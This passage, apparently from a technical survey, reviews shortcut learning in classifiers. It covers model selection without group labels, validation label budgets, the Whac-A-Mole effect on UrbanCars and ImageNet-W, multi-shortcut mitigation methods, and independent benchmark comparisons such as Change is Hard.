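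In MultiNLI, the three classes are equally large but the groups are not. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80.0% for contradictions, 81.4% for neutral pairs and 86.0% for entailments. Contradictions are the worst class, but the worst group is neutral pairs with a negation word, at 67.9%. A model could improve on contradictions, and so raise its worst-class accuracy, by relying more on negation words, which would probably make it worse on that group. Worst-class accuracy would also barely reflect a failure on the group, which is only 2.9% of the neutral class.

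Worst-class accuracy also misses the background shortcut in Waterbirds if the validation data are as skewed as the training data.

### Pseudo-labelled validation groups

Another option is to guess the groups in the validation set and choose the hyperparameters that perform best on the worst-performing group. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by their visual features, assigns each validation image to one of these clusters, and uses these pseudo-groups for model selection. It reports that this was effective on image datasets. Cross-risk minimization (XRM) also infers groups for validation. Garg and colleagues tuned their classification tree without group labels, using a validation score they call pWGA.

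The pseudo-groups have to match the real ones reasonably well. Suppose only a third of a pseudo-group belongs to the real minority group. If accuracy on the minority examples falls by 30 points and stays the same on the others, accuracy on the pseudo-group falls by only 10 points. Another pseudo-group might then have lower accuracy, and the criterion would miss the failure. Clusters based on pose or lighting could be even less useful, because the minority examples might be spread over all of them.

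If a method infers the wrong groups and uses them for both training and model selection, a good validation score shows only that the model has improved on those groups. This is a particular risk when the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, because methods such as EIIL then treat the core feature as the shortcut.

### Selection by a biased reference model

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, define pseudo-groups with a reference model that is meant to rely on the shortcut. They first train a network on the images alone, without class labels, and then fit a linear classifier on its frozen features to predict the class. The prediction of this reference model, $\hat{y}_B$, stands in for the spurious attribute. For $K$ classes, they sort the validation data into $K^2$ cells and average a candidate model's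 accuracy over them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{\hat{y}_B} \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } S_{y,\hat{y}_B}$$

The cell $S_{y,\hat{y}_B}$ contains the examples with label $y$ for which the reference model predicts $\hat{y}_B$. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds that the reference model mistakes for landbirds should mostly have land backgrounds. Tsirigotis and colleagues found that taking the minimum over the cells worked better than taking the average for tasks with few classes, and they used the minimum for Waterbirds and CelebA.

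They combined this criterion with a training method called unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), which uses the same reference model. The table compares uLA with other methods, including logit correction, the earlier method it builds on, and MaskTune, which hides parts of the input in a second training phase.

| Method | Group labels for validation | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
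| Logit correction | Yes | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| JTT | Yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| uLA | No | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| MaskTune | No | 86.4% | 78.0% |

The loss from giving up validation labels seems modest, but the comparison also reflects differences in training, and uLA's result on CelebA varied by 3.7 points between seeds. A more direct test used a version of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) in which the class was spuriously linked to the type of image corruption. Across many hyperparameter settings, the criterion had a correlation of 0.82 with group-balanced test accuracy. The correlation was 0.69 when the reference model was trained on class labels throughout, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

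The criterion fails when the reference model is too accurate. A network that fits its training set completely may also classify nearly all validation examples correctly, leaving few examples in the cells where label and prediction differ. Tsirigotis and colleagues note that the criterion then reduces to accuracy on data like the training set. A linear classifier on frozen features is less likely to fit its training set completely, but its training length still needs tuning.

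No validation criterion can measure accuracy on a group that is missing from the validation data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case on a task of recognizing the shape of colored objects in photographs, where a robot arm held each object. Half the shape-color combinations were missing from both the training and validation data. Group-balanced test accuracy was 47.7% for ERM, 46.0% for group DRO and 80.5% for uLA. Tsirigotis and colleagues credit uLA's gain to its pretraining, because the reference model did not recover the spurious attribute well in this task.

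### Methods with little to tune

MaskTune avoids the selection problem by using no validation procedure. It does about as well as uLA on Waterbirds but 8.5 points worse on CelebA.

LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced last-layer retraining uses fixed settings, so it needs no group labels for tuning either. But it did much worse than deep feature reweighting (DFR) on CelebA, and on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, it did worse than ERM trained on all the data. Class balancing therefore has the same weakness as worst-class accuracy, so neither is a good fallback when the other fails.

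Kumar's blur test removes the need to choose a stopping epoch for the first model, but the final model still needs a learning rate and weight decay.

Fixed settings can also depend indirectly on group labels. If researchers develop a method while monitoring its WGA on the standard benchmarks, its defaults will suit those benchmarks but may not suit a new dataset.

### How many labels are enough

The size of the smallest group matters more than the total number of labels. If a validation set contains five waterbirds on land, each error changes the measured accuracy on that group by 20 points. If 50 candidate models all have a true accuracy of 80% on the group, about 16 will classify all five images correctly, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

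Accuracy on the same group can also rank models in the wrong order. If one model has a true accuracy of 80% and another 60%, and their errors are independent, the worse model scores higher on five images 14% of the time, and the two tie 21% of the time. With 50 images, the worse model scores higher only about 1% of the time. Smaller differences in accuracy take more images to detect. If the true accuracies are 85% and 80%, the worse model scores higher about a quarter of the time with 50 images, and about a tenth of the time with the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set.

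With very few validation examples, selecting hyperparameters by worst-group performance can be counterproductive. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, found that tuning on worst-group loss sometimes led to a higher worst-group loss than tuning on total loss, because the worst-group estimate was noisy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also reports that having few minority examples in the validation data led to the selection of poorer models.

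Liu and colleagues tested JTT with smaller validation sets. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested their method, SSA, with the same numbers of labels. The table shows both sets of results and the approximate size of the smallest group.

| Dataset | Group-labelled images | In the smallest group | JTT, WGA | SSA, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 86.7% | 89.0% |
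| Waterbirds | 240 | 27 | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| Waterbirds | 120 | 13 | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| Waterbirds | 60 | 7 | 76.0% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| CelebA | 3,973 | 36 | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | 1,987 | 18 | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 993 | 9 | 82.2% | 86.7% |

On Waterbirds, JTT kept its worst-group accuracy with about 120 group-labelled validation examples but lost more than 10 points with 60. The caption in the JTT paper places this drop on CelebA, but the drop is in its Waterbirds numbers. On CelebA, JTT kept its worst-group accuracy even with only nine blond men in the validation set. The three identical CelebA scores suggest that the different validation sets selected the same settings. These are single results without error bars, so they don't establish nine or thirteen examples as a safe minimum.

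A method that is less sensitive to its hyperparameters needs fewer group-labelled validation examples to tune them. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) needed only five on Waterbirds. Five examples are too few to measure worst-group accuracy, but a poor choice of AFR's main hyperparameter did little harm.

Teams can also find examples of rare groups with fewer group labels by using the class labels they already have. Finding 50 blond men in CelebA's validation set would take about 5,500 group labels if faces were picked at random, but about 840 if they were picked from the blond class, where men make up 6%. Some faces in the other class need group labels too, in case the model does worst on a group in that class.

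### Tuning or training with the same labels

JTT uses its group labels only to compare finished models. SSA also trains on them, in four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the spurious attribute from part of the group-labelled data, along with its own confident predictions on unlabelled training examples.
2. Set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that each one contributes about the same number of examples.
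3. Use the network to give the rest of the training data pseudo-labels.
4. Run group DRO on these pseudo-labels, and use the group-labelled data again to tune it.

The separate thresholds matter because the network becomes confident about the large groups first. With 5% of CelebA's validation labels, blond men made up 0.7% of the examples used in step 1 under a single threshold, compared with 29.5% under separate thresholds. Separate thresholds also raised the network's accuracy in predicting the gender of blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%.

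SSA beat JTT at every label budget in the table. With 5% of the validation labels, it reached 76.5% on MultiNLI and 69.5% on CivilComments, about the same as group DRO with group labels for all the training data. Part of its lead over JTT may come from its use of group DRO in the last step, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training on the labels. SSA takes more computation because it trains the attribute predictor several times on different parts of the data before the final run.

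Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) and DFR both adjust only the last layer, but SELF uses group labels to tune hyperparameters, while DFR uses them to build its balanced retraining set. LaBonte and colleagues reduced the group labels for both methods to as few as six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. SELF kept more of its performance than DFR when labels were very scarce. A random sample of 99 CelebA faces contains only about one blond man, so SELF's advantage probably comes from its low sensitivity to hyperparameters rather than from selecting them accurately.

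Training on group labels is usually the better choice when there are plenty of them. With its full retraining set, DFR beat SELF by 3.1 points on CelebA. AFR likewise leads DFR when labels are very scarce but falls behind when there are more. A project with only a handful of minority examples is therefore better off using them to tune a method with few sensitive settings. Once it has dozens, it can train on some and keep the rest for selection, or use them for both in turn, as Kirichenko and colleagues do with DFR.

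## When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Group labels, whether used for training or only for tuning, cover only the attributes someone chose to label. Most benchmarks have one such attribute, but real images can contain several shortcuts at once. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that methods that reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut often increase its reliance on another.

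### UrbanCars and its three gaps

To study the effect under controlled conditions, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts of known strength. Each image shows a car in the center and another object to its right, both pasted onto a background photograph. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban cars usually appear in an alley or at a crosswalk, next to something like a fire hydrant or stop sign. Country cars usually appear on a forest or field road, next to a cow, horse or sheep.

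The background and the object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Two kinds of car, two kinds of background and two kinds of object make eight groups.

| Background | Object | Share of training set | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% | 190 |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% | 190 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% | 10 |

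All eight groups in the test set are the same size. The worst group is normally one in which both cues are unusual, so worst-group accuracy (WGA) could miss a change in the balance between the two shortcuts. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps, each measured as a drop from in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups by their training shares. The background gap is the drop on cars with only the background unusual, the object gap is the drop on cars with only the object unusual, and the combined gap is the drop on cars with both unusual.

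The ERM model had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when the co-occurring object was unusual, and 69.2 points lower when both were. In that last case it classified 28.4% of cars correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Labels for only one shortcut

Li and colleagues then gave several methods labels for one shortcut but not the other. One of these methods, domain-independent training, uses shared features but learns a separate classifier for each value of the labelled attribute. The table gives the gaps in points, and a negative gap means accuracy was higher than in distribution.

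| Method | Background labels: background gap | Background labels: object gap | Background labels: combined gap | Object labels: background gap | Object labels: object gap | Object labels: combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (labels for tuning only) | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Domain-independent training | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
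| Group subsampling | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| DFR | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Every method narrowed the gap for the labelled shortcut and widened the gap for the hidden one. Group DRO with background labels widened the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9 points. Group subsampling with object labels widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points, and its accuracy on cars with only an unusual background fell from 82.2% to 32.9%.

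Subsampling by label and object keeps 200 car images from each of four groups, so the model learns from only 800 of the original 8,000. The object then no longer predicts the label, but the background still matches the label in about 95% of the remaining images.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changed both gaps the least. Li and colleagues call last-layer retraining the more conservative choice, because it corrects the labelled shortcut less but is also less likely to make a hidden one much worse.

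### Why Just Train Twice changes sides

Methods that infer groups had the same problem. Just Train Twice (JTT) and EIIL both infer their groups from a briefly trained ERM model, and the shortcut they strengthened depended on how long that model was trained. The table shows the gaps when Li and colleagues trained it for one or two passes through the data.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
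|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one pass | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

The reversal comes from the order in which ERM learns the two shortcuts. Li and colleagues measured how often its predictions matched the type of background and object in the balanced validation set, where a model that ignored a cue would match it half the time. After one pass through the training data, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. The first model's mistakes at that point are therefore mostly cars on unusual backgrounds. JTT repeats these images 100 times, which breaks the link between background and label. But about 95% of cars on unusual backgrounds still have their usual object, so the repeated images strengthen the object shortcut.

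After two passes, the predictions matched the background and the object about equally often, in roughly 71% of images each. The mistakes now included more cars with unusual objects, and most of those cars had their usual background. This explains why the balance shifted towards the background. It does not fully explain why the background gap became wider than ERM's, since equal reliance should have made JTT correct both shortcuts about equally.

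Training JTT's first model for longer, 40 to 60 passes, did not solve the problem. The gaps were almost the same as ERM's, probably because the first model had few training errors left. Giving Learning from Failure a second biased network to catch the second shortcut did not help either. The object gap was 12.7 points, slightly wider than ERM's. Li and colleagues chose the final stopping point for all these methods by WGA over all eight groups, so even complete labels in tuning did not prevent the effect.

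*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) introduced the group inference method Spare and reports that it excels on UrbanCars. Alavi could not reproduce this result. Alavi's re-implementation reached a WGA of 22.9% with the optimizer settings used for every other method and 32.3% with the original paper's settings, compared with 20.0% for ERM. Alavi found no published code, so differences in implementation may be responsible.

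### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that was already in ImageNet. Many training images in the carton class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in the validation set has one. To test for the shortcut, they made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation image, which lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%.

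The watermark gap is the drop in accuracy over all classes when a watermark is added to the images, and the carton gap is the rise in accuracy on cartons. The carton gap was 40 points for the ResNet-50 and 12 to 16 points for versions of CLIP that had never trained on ImageNet. At least one of CLIP's pretraining datasets also contains watermarked cartons.

ImageNet classifiers also rely on texture and background, so Li and colleagues tested edits aimed at each of the three shortcuts, retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The texture gap is the drop in accuracy on images with altered textures, and the background gap is the drop when an image's background comes from another class rather than its own.

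| Training | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Altered textures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Replaced backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each kind of edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted. The edits could plausibly have caused the side effects, because altering the textures leaves the watermark legible or makes it stand out more, and replacing the background leaves it in place over the object. But the side effects are small. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the increase in the carton gap from 30 to 36 points amounts to three images. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect.

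### How one shortcut can hide another

Alavi derived conditions for the effect in a linear model. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature points to the correct label with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Logistic regression with unlimited data then weighs each feature by the log-odds of its reliability:

$$s = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has $s = \log 9 \approx 2.20$. Removing a shortcut here means training on edited examples in which it is random. Its weight then falls to zero, while the other weights stay the same. For a group of examples whose core feature is correct, the margin is

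$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{misleading}} s_j$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that remain. The model classifies the group correctly if $M$ is positive.

Suppose the core feature is 90% reliable (2.20), shortcut one is 95% reliable (2.94) and shortcut two is 80% reliable (1.39). The table gives the margin of every group.

| Group | Nothing removed | Shortcut two removed | Shortcut one removed | Both removed |
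|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only shortcut one misleads | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only shortcut two misleads | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Both shortcuts mislead | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

Where only shortcut one misleads, the core feature and shortcut two together outweigh it by 0.64. Removing shortcut two lowers the margin to −0.75, so the model now misclassifies a group it used to classify correctly. In general, removing a shortcut $j$ that supports the correct label causes this error exactly when the original margin satisfies $0 < M \le s_j$. The weight on shortcut one hasn't changed, but the model looks more dependent on it because shortcut two no longer offsets its mistakes.

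Removing shortcut one instead lets the model classify every group correctly, even though shortcut two remains. Removing the strongest shortcuts is enough, as long as the core feature then outweighs the remaining ones combined.

The domain-independent model in Li and colleagues' experiment fits this account well. With object labels, it correctly classified about 58% of cars on unusual backgrounds, whether or not the object was the usual one. ERM scored 82.2% with the usual object and 28.8% with an unusual one, so removing the object's influence lowered accuracy on the first set of cars and raised it on the second. Group subsampling also made the object almost irrelevant, but its accuracy on both sets was only slightly above 30%. The loss of support alone does not explain such low accuracy, so the small training set probably contributed.

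### Whether the worst group can get worse

In Alavi's model, the worst group is always the one for which every remaining shortcut points to the wrong label. Its margin is the core feature's log-odds minus those of all the remaining shortcuts. Removing any shortcut takes away one of the subtracted terms, so this margin can only rise. In the example, removing shortcut two raises the margin from −2.13 to −0.75, and removing shortcut one instead raises it to 0.81.

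WGA can therefore fail to reflect the damage. Removing shortcut two increases the number of groups the model misclassifies from one to two, but WGA over these groups is 0% both before and after.

Li and colleagues' combined gaps mostly agree with the prediction. All eight results with labels for a single shortcut show a smaller combined gap than ERM and higher accuracy on the cars with two unusual cues. CutMix, a general augmentation method that uses no shortcut labels, is the clear exception. It widened the combined gap from 69.2 to 86.5 points and lowered accuracy on those cars from 28.4% to 10.1%. Three other methods widened the gap by at most 2.2 points, less than the sampling error of about three points for 250 test images.

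The theorem's guarantee applies only to edits that make a shortcut random and leave everything else alone. CutMix does not remove a shortcut, so it does not contradict the theorem. It pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Li and colleagues argue that this trains the network to predict from whatever fills most of the image, usually the background. On Waterbirds, where the background is the only intended shortcut, CutMix lowered WGA from 73.9% to 47.4%.

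### Tests on deep networks

Real networks don't simply add up independent features, so Alavi tested the predictions on images. The first test used photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of training images. Alavi trained a network from scratch for every combination of removed shortcuts and measured all 16 groups.

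ERM was 99.2% accurate on average but had a WGA of 0%. With all four shortcuts removed, WGA was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. When Alavi removed a shortcut that agreed with the label but left one that conflicted with it, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

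Groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been removed lost 8.5 points after further removals, contrary to the prediction that they would be unaffected. Alavi explains that the network often could not recognize the animal and had been relying on shortcuts that agreed with the correct label.

The second test added a copyright watermark to Waterbirds. The background matched the label in 95% of training images, and the watermark matched the label in 90%. Alavi fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. For each shortcut removed, the table gives accuracy before and after removal on the group that only the remaining shortcut misleads.

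| Shortcut removed | Group that only the other shortcut misleads | Before | After | WGA before | WGA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Misleading watermark | 97.3% | 93.5% | 66.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | Misleading background | 91.9% | 86.2% | 66.5% | 85.8% |

The effect is much smaller here than in the first test, probably because a pretrained network recognizes birds well enough to rely less on shortcuts. Removing both shortcuts raised WGA to 98.2%.

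Alavi's results also suggest that the swap test described earlier should measure the change in the model's score rather than count how often the prediction changes. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images, changing one rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven still indicated the original class. Counting changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring the change in score detected all eight.

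### Labels or edits for every shortcut

The most direct remedy is to label all the shortcuts. The table shows Li and colleagues' results with labels for both shortcuts, and with their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, which doesn't need these labels in training. The last column gives accuracy on cars with two unusual cues.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Accuracy with both unusual |
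|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 75.2% |
| Domain-independent training | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 89.4% |
| Group subsampling | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 64.8% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 | 44.5% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 90.8% |

No method strengthened either shortcut. But small gaps can be misleading, because a method can also narrow them by doing worse in distribution. Group subsampling has a smaller combined gap than group DRO, yet it is ten points less accurate on the hardest cars. It trained on only 80 images, ten from each group.

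DFR's weak result comes partly from its retraining data. Li and colleagues drew the balanced subset from images already used to train the network. When Alavi used the balanced validation set instead, DFR had a combined gap of 3.6 points and a WGA of 86.9%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO.

Labelling every shortcut becomes impractical as their number grows, because each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups and shrinks the smallest one. With three independent shortcuts that are each 95% reliable, only one training image in 8,000 would contradict all three.

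To use Last Layer Ensemble, developers must know what the shortcuts are and have an edit that changes each one. The method trains one last layer on the original images and another for each kind of edit. Another classifier learns to recognize which edit an image has had, and its output determines how much weight each layer's prediction gets at test time. Li and colleagues keep the layers separate because one kind of edit can interfere with another. For example, altering textures can make a watermark more visible.

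On UrbanCars, the edits swap backgrounds and objects between the two classes, using the same outlines that Li and colleagues used to assemble the images. The method also depends on training the whole network on this dataset, since the combined gap was 43.3 points with frozen features instead of 5.9. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may strengthen a shortcut nobody has identified. They recommend that people first find and interpret the shortcuts, because the core feature cannot be identified without further assumptions or information.

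### Balancing conflicts between groups

In *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) group examples by which of their spurious attributes are the usual ones for their class. Two attributes give four groups, each containing all the classes. The method needs labels for every spurious attribute, and it treats the groups' losses as competing objectives. A training step that strengthens a shortcut lowers the loss of some groups and raises that of others, whereas a step towards the core feature can lower the loss of every group.

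Training minimizes a weighted sum of the group losses $L_g$. The weights $w_g$ are positive, sum to 1, and change during training to minimize

$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta) + \lambda \left\| \sum_g w_g \nabla_\theta L_g(\theta) \right\|^2$$

The second term is zero when the weighted gradients cancel, which happens when no small step can improve every group at once. The first term favors the group with the lowest training loss, the opposite of what group DRO does. Kim and colleagues justify this by arguing that a network memorizes the rarest group, which then has the lowest training loss and the worst test accuracy. The argument may not hold under strong regularization, which makes memorization harder.

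Kim and colleagues also introduced MultiCelebA, where the task is to recognize high cheekbones and the spurious attributes are gender and age. Only 0.22% of its training images go against both spurious correlations. They report that their method did best on MultiCelebA, UrbanCars and a set of digits with several color shortcuts.

### Spreading the model's attention

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for transformers that needs neither labels nor a list of shortcuts. The method first trains a source model with an added penalty on confident mistakes, since reliance on shortcuts often goes with overconfidence. A second model then learns from the source model's predictions. During this training, the method hides a random 10% to 20% of the positions the second model attends to, so that it cannot depend on one region. It also keeps the second model's attention on the remaining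 positions close to the source model's.

On a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs with added watermarks, MiMu raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. None of the nine other mitigation methods changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points in any of these three settings, so this test shows little of the Whac-A-Mole effect. Zhao and colleagues measured average accuracy on altered images, not WGA.

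The gains on text were less even. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the shortcut was the number of words they share. On test pairs with many words in common, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% when the meanings differed, but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% when the meanings matched. Part of the improvement may come from predicting "different" more often.

### Edits proposed from the model's mistakes

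Alavi's own remedy, described earlier, needs no list of shortcuts because it uses the model's mistakes to choose which edits to try. The table compares edits made by an image generator with exact edits, which are chosen from an oracle library of the operations used to build the benchmarks. It includes two versions of Spawrious, a dataset of dog pictures in which location is the shortcut.

| Benchmark | ERM, WGA | Oracle library, WGA | Generated edits, WGA | Best method with group labels, WGA |
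|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% (DFR) |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% (DFR) |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% (DFR) |
| CelebA | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% | 89.9% (DFR) |
| Spawrious, one location per class | 55.1% | Not available | 73.2% | 80.1% (group DRO) |
| Spawrious, several locations per class | 34.1% | Not available | 46.5% | 44.1% (DFR) |

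The oracle results show that the procedure can recognize which of a few known edits matter. They provide little evidence about photographs that were not assembled from separate parts, for which no library of known edits exists.

Generated edits rarely damaged the bird or car, but they often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On UrbanCars, the generator disrupted the second shortcut, the co-occurring object, only incidentally, by repainting it along with the background. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three runs. On CelebA, two of three runs kept no edits. In the third, a check rejected the direct gender edit because it too often changed the person's hair color or identity.

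Edits that change the core feature are a serious risk when some shortcuts remain. In Alavi's linear model, if $p$ is the reliability of the core feature, $R$ the summed log-odds of the remaining shortcuts and $\sigma$ the logistic function, every group stays correct as long as the share of such edits is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

In the worked example, this limit is 12.5% with shortcut one removed and 50% with both removed. On Waterbirds with watermarks, where Alavi removed only the background, getting 5% of the edits wrong lowered WGA from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the formula had predicted a tolerance of 10%. A correction for unequal class sizes, which Alavi derived after seeing this result, lowers the predicted tolerance to 3%.

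*BiasEdit* (2026) also edits images to counter several shortcuts. It tests on a version of CelebA in which smiling people are mostly young women and unsmiling people are mostly older men. ERM had a WGA of 46.9%. Learning from Failure raised it to 51.1%, but accuracy on data like the training set fell from 96.6% to 62.2%. *BiasEdit* reports better results for its own method.

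## How much the methods gain in independent comparisons

Researchers who introduce a method usually run the competing methods themselves or copy their published scores, and either choice can favor the new method. Three studies instead test many methods under one protocol. *Change is Hard* compares 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models. Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to compare eight methods with ERM on five image datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, tests five methods on scarce data with very strong spurious correlations.

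### Which kinds of shift the methods correct

*Change is Hard* treats an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which should be the same in training and test data. The other two can change, which gives four basic kinds of shift:

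- Spurious correlation: the attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test data.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

One dataset can have several of these. To measure the link between attribute $A$ and label $Y$, the paper divides their mutual information $I$ by the average of their entropies $H$:

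$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\, I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}$$

The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The table compares ERM with the best of 16 other methods when no group labels are available, even for tuning. The class gap is the share of the largest class minus that of the smallest.

| Dataset | Shifts | NMI | Class gap | ERM, WGA | Best other method, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
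| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 0.67 | 54 points | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.11 | 70 points | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 0.13 | 13 points | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| CivilComments | Both imbalances | 0.02 | 65 points | 63.2% | 68.6% |
| CheXpert | Both imbalances | Below 0.001 | 80 points | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 0.04 | 0.1 points | 66.4% | 66.8% |
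| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 0.01 | 20 points | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | Not available | 0 points | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| NICO++ | Attribute generalization, both imbalances | 0.04 | 3 points | 35.0% | 38.0% |

The paper concludes that current methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, barely help with attribute imbalance, and don't help with attribute generalization. Picking the best of 16 methods exaggerates every gain, so the smallest gains in the table are probably not real improvements.

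The results for attribute imbalance, however, depend on whether group labels are available. Without them, these methods can balance only the classes, which does little for a rare attribute. When every training example had a group label, group DRO beat ERM by 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 points on MIMIC-CXR.

Another experiment balanced the data separately for the network's body and its last layer. Balancing the last layer raised WGA by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9 on those dominated by class imbalance, but made no difference under attribute imbalance. Balancing the body changed WGA by about one point or less under every kind of shift. These results support last-layer retraining as a remedy for shortcuts, but not for groups that are merely rare.

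### Accuracy by method and label supply

The next table averages WGA over Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, and shows CheXpert separately. All the numbers come from *Change is Hard*. Classifier retraining refits the last layer with balanced sampling, and LISA trains on blends of examples from different groups or classes.

| Method | Four benchmarks, all group labels | Four benchmarks, validation labels only | Four benchmarks, no group labels | CheXpert, all group labels | CheXpert, validation labels only | CheXpert, no group labels |
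|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.1% | 50.2% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.9% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 68.9% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 61.3% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Classifier retraining | 77.2% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Balanced sampling | 77.7% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 75.3% | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 72.6% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
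| Loss weighting | 79.5% | 72.9% | 66.3% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| DFR | 79.9% | 76.4% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
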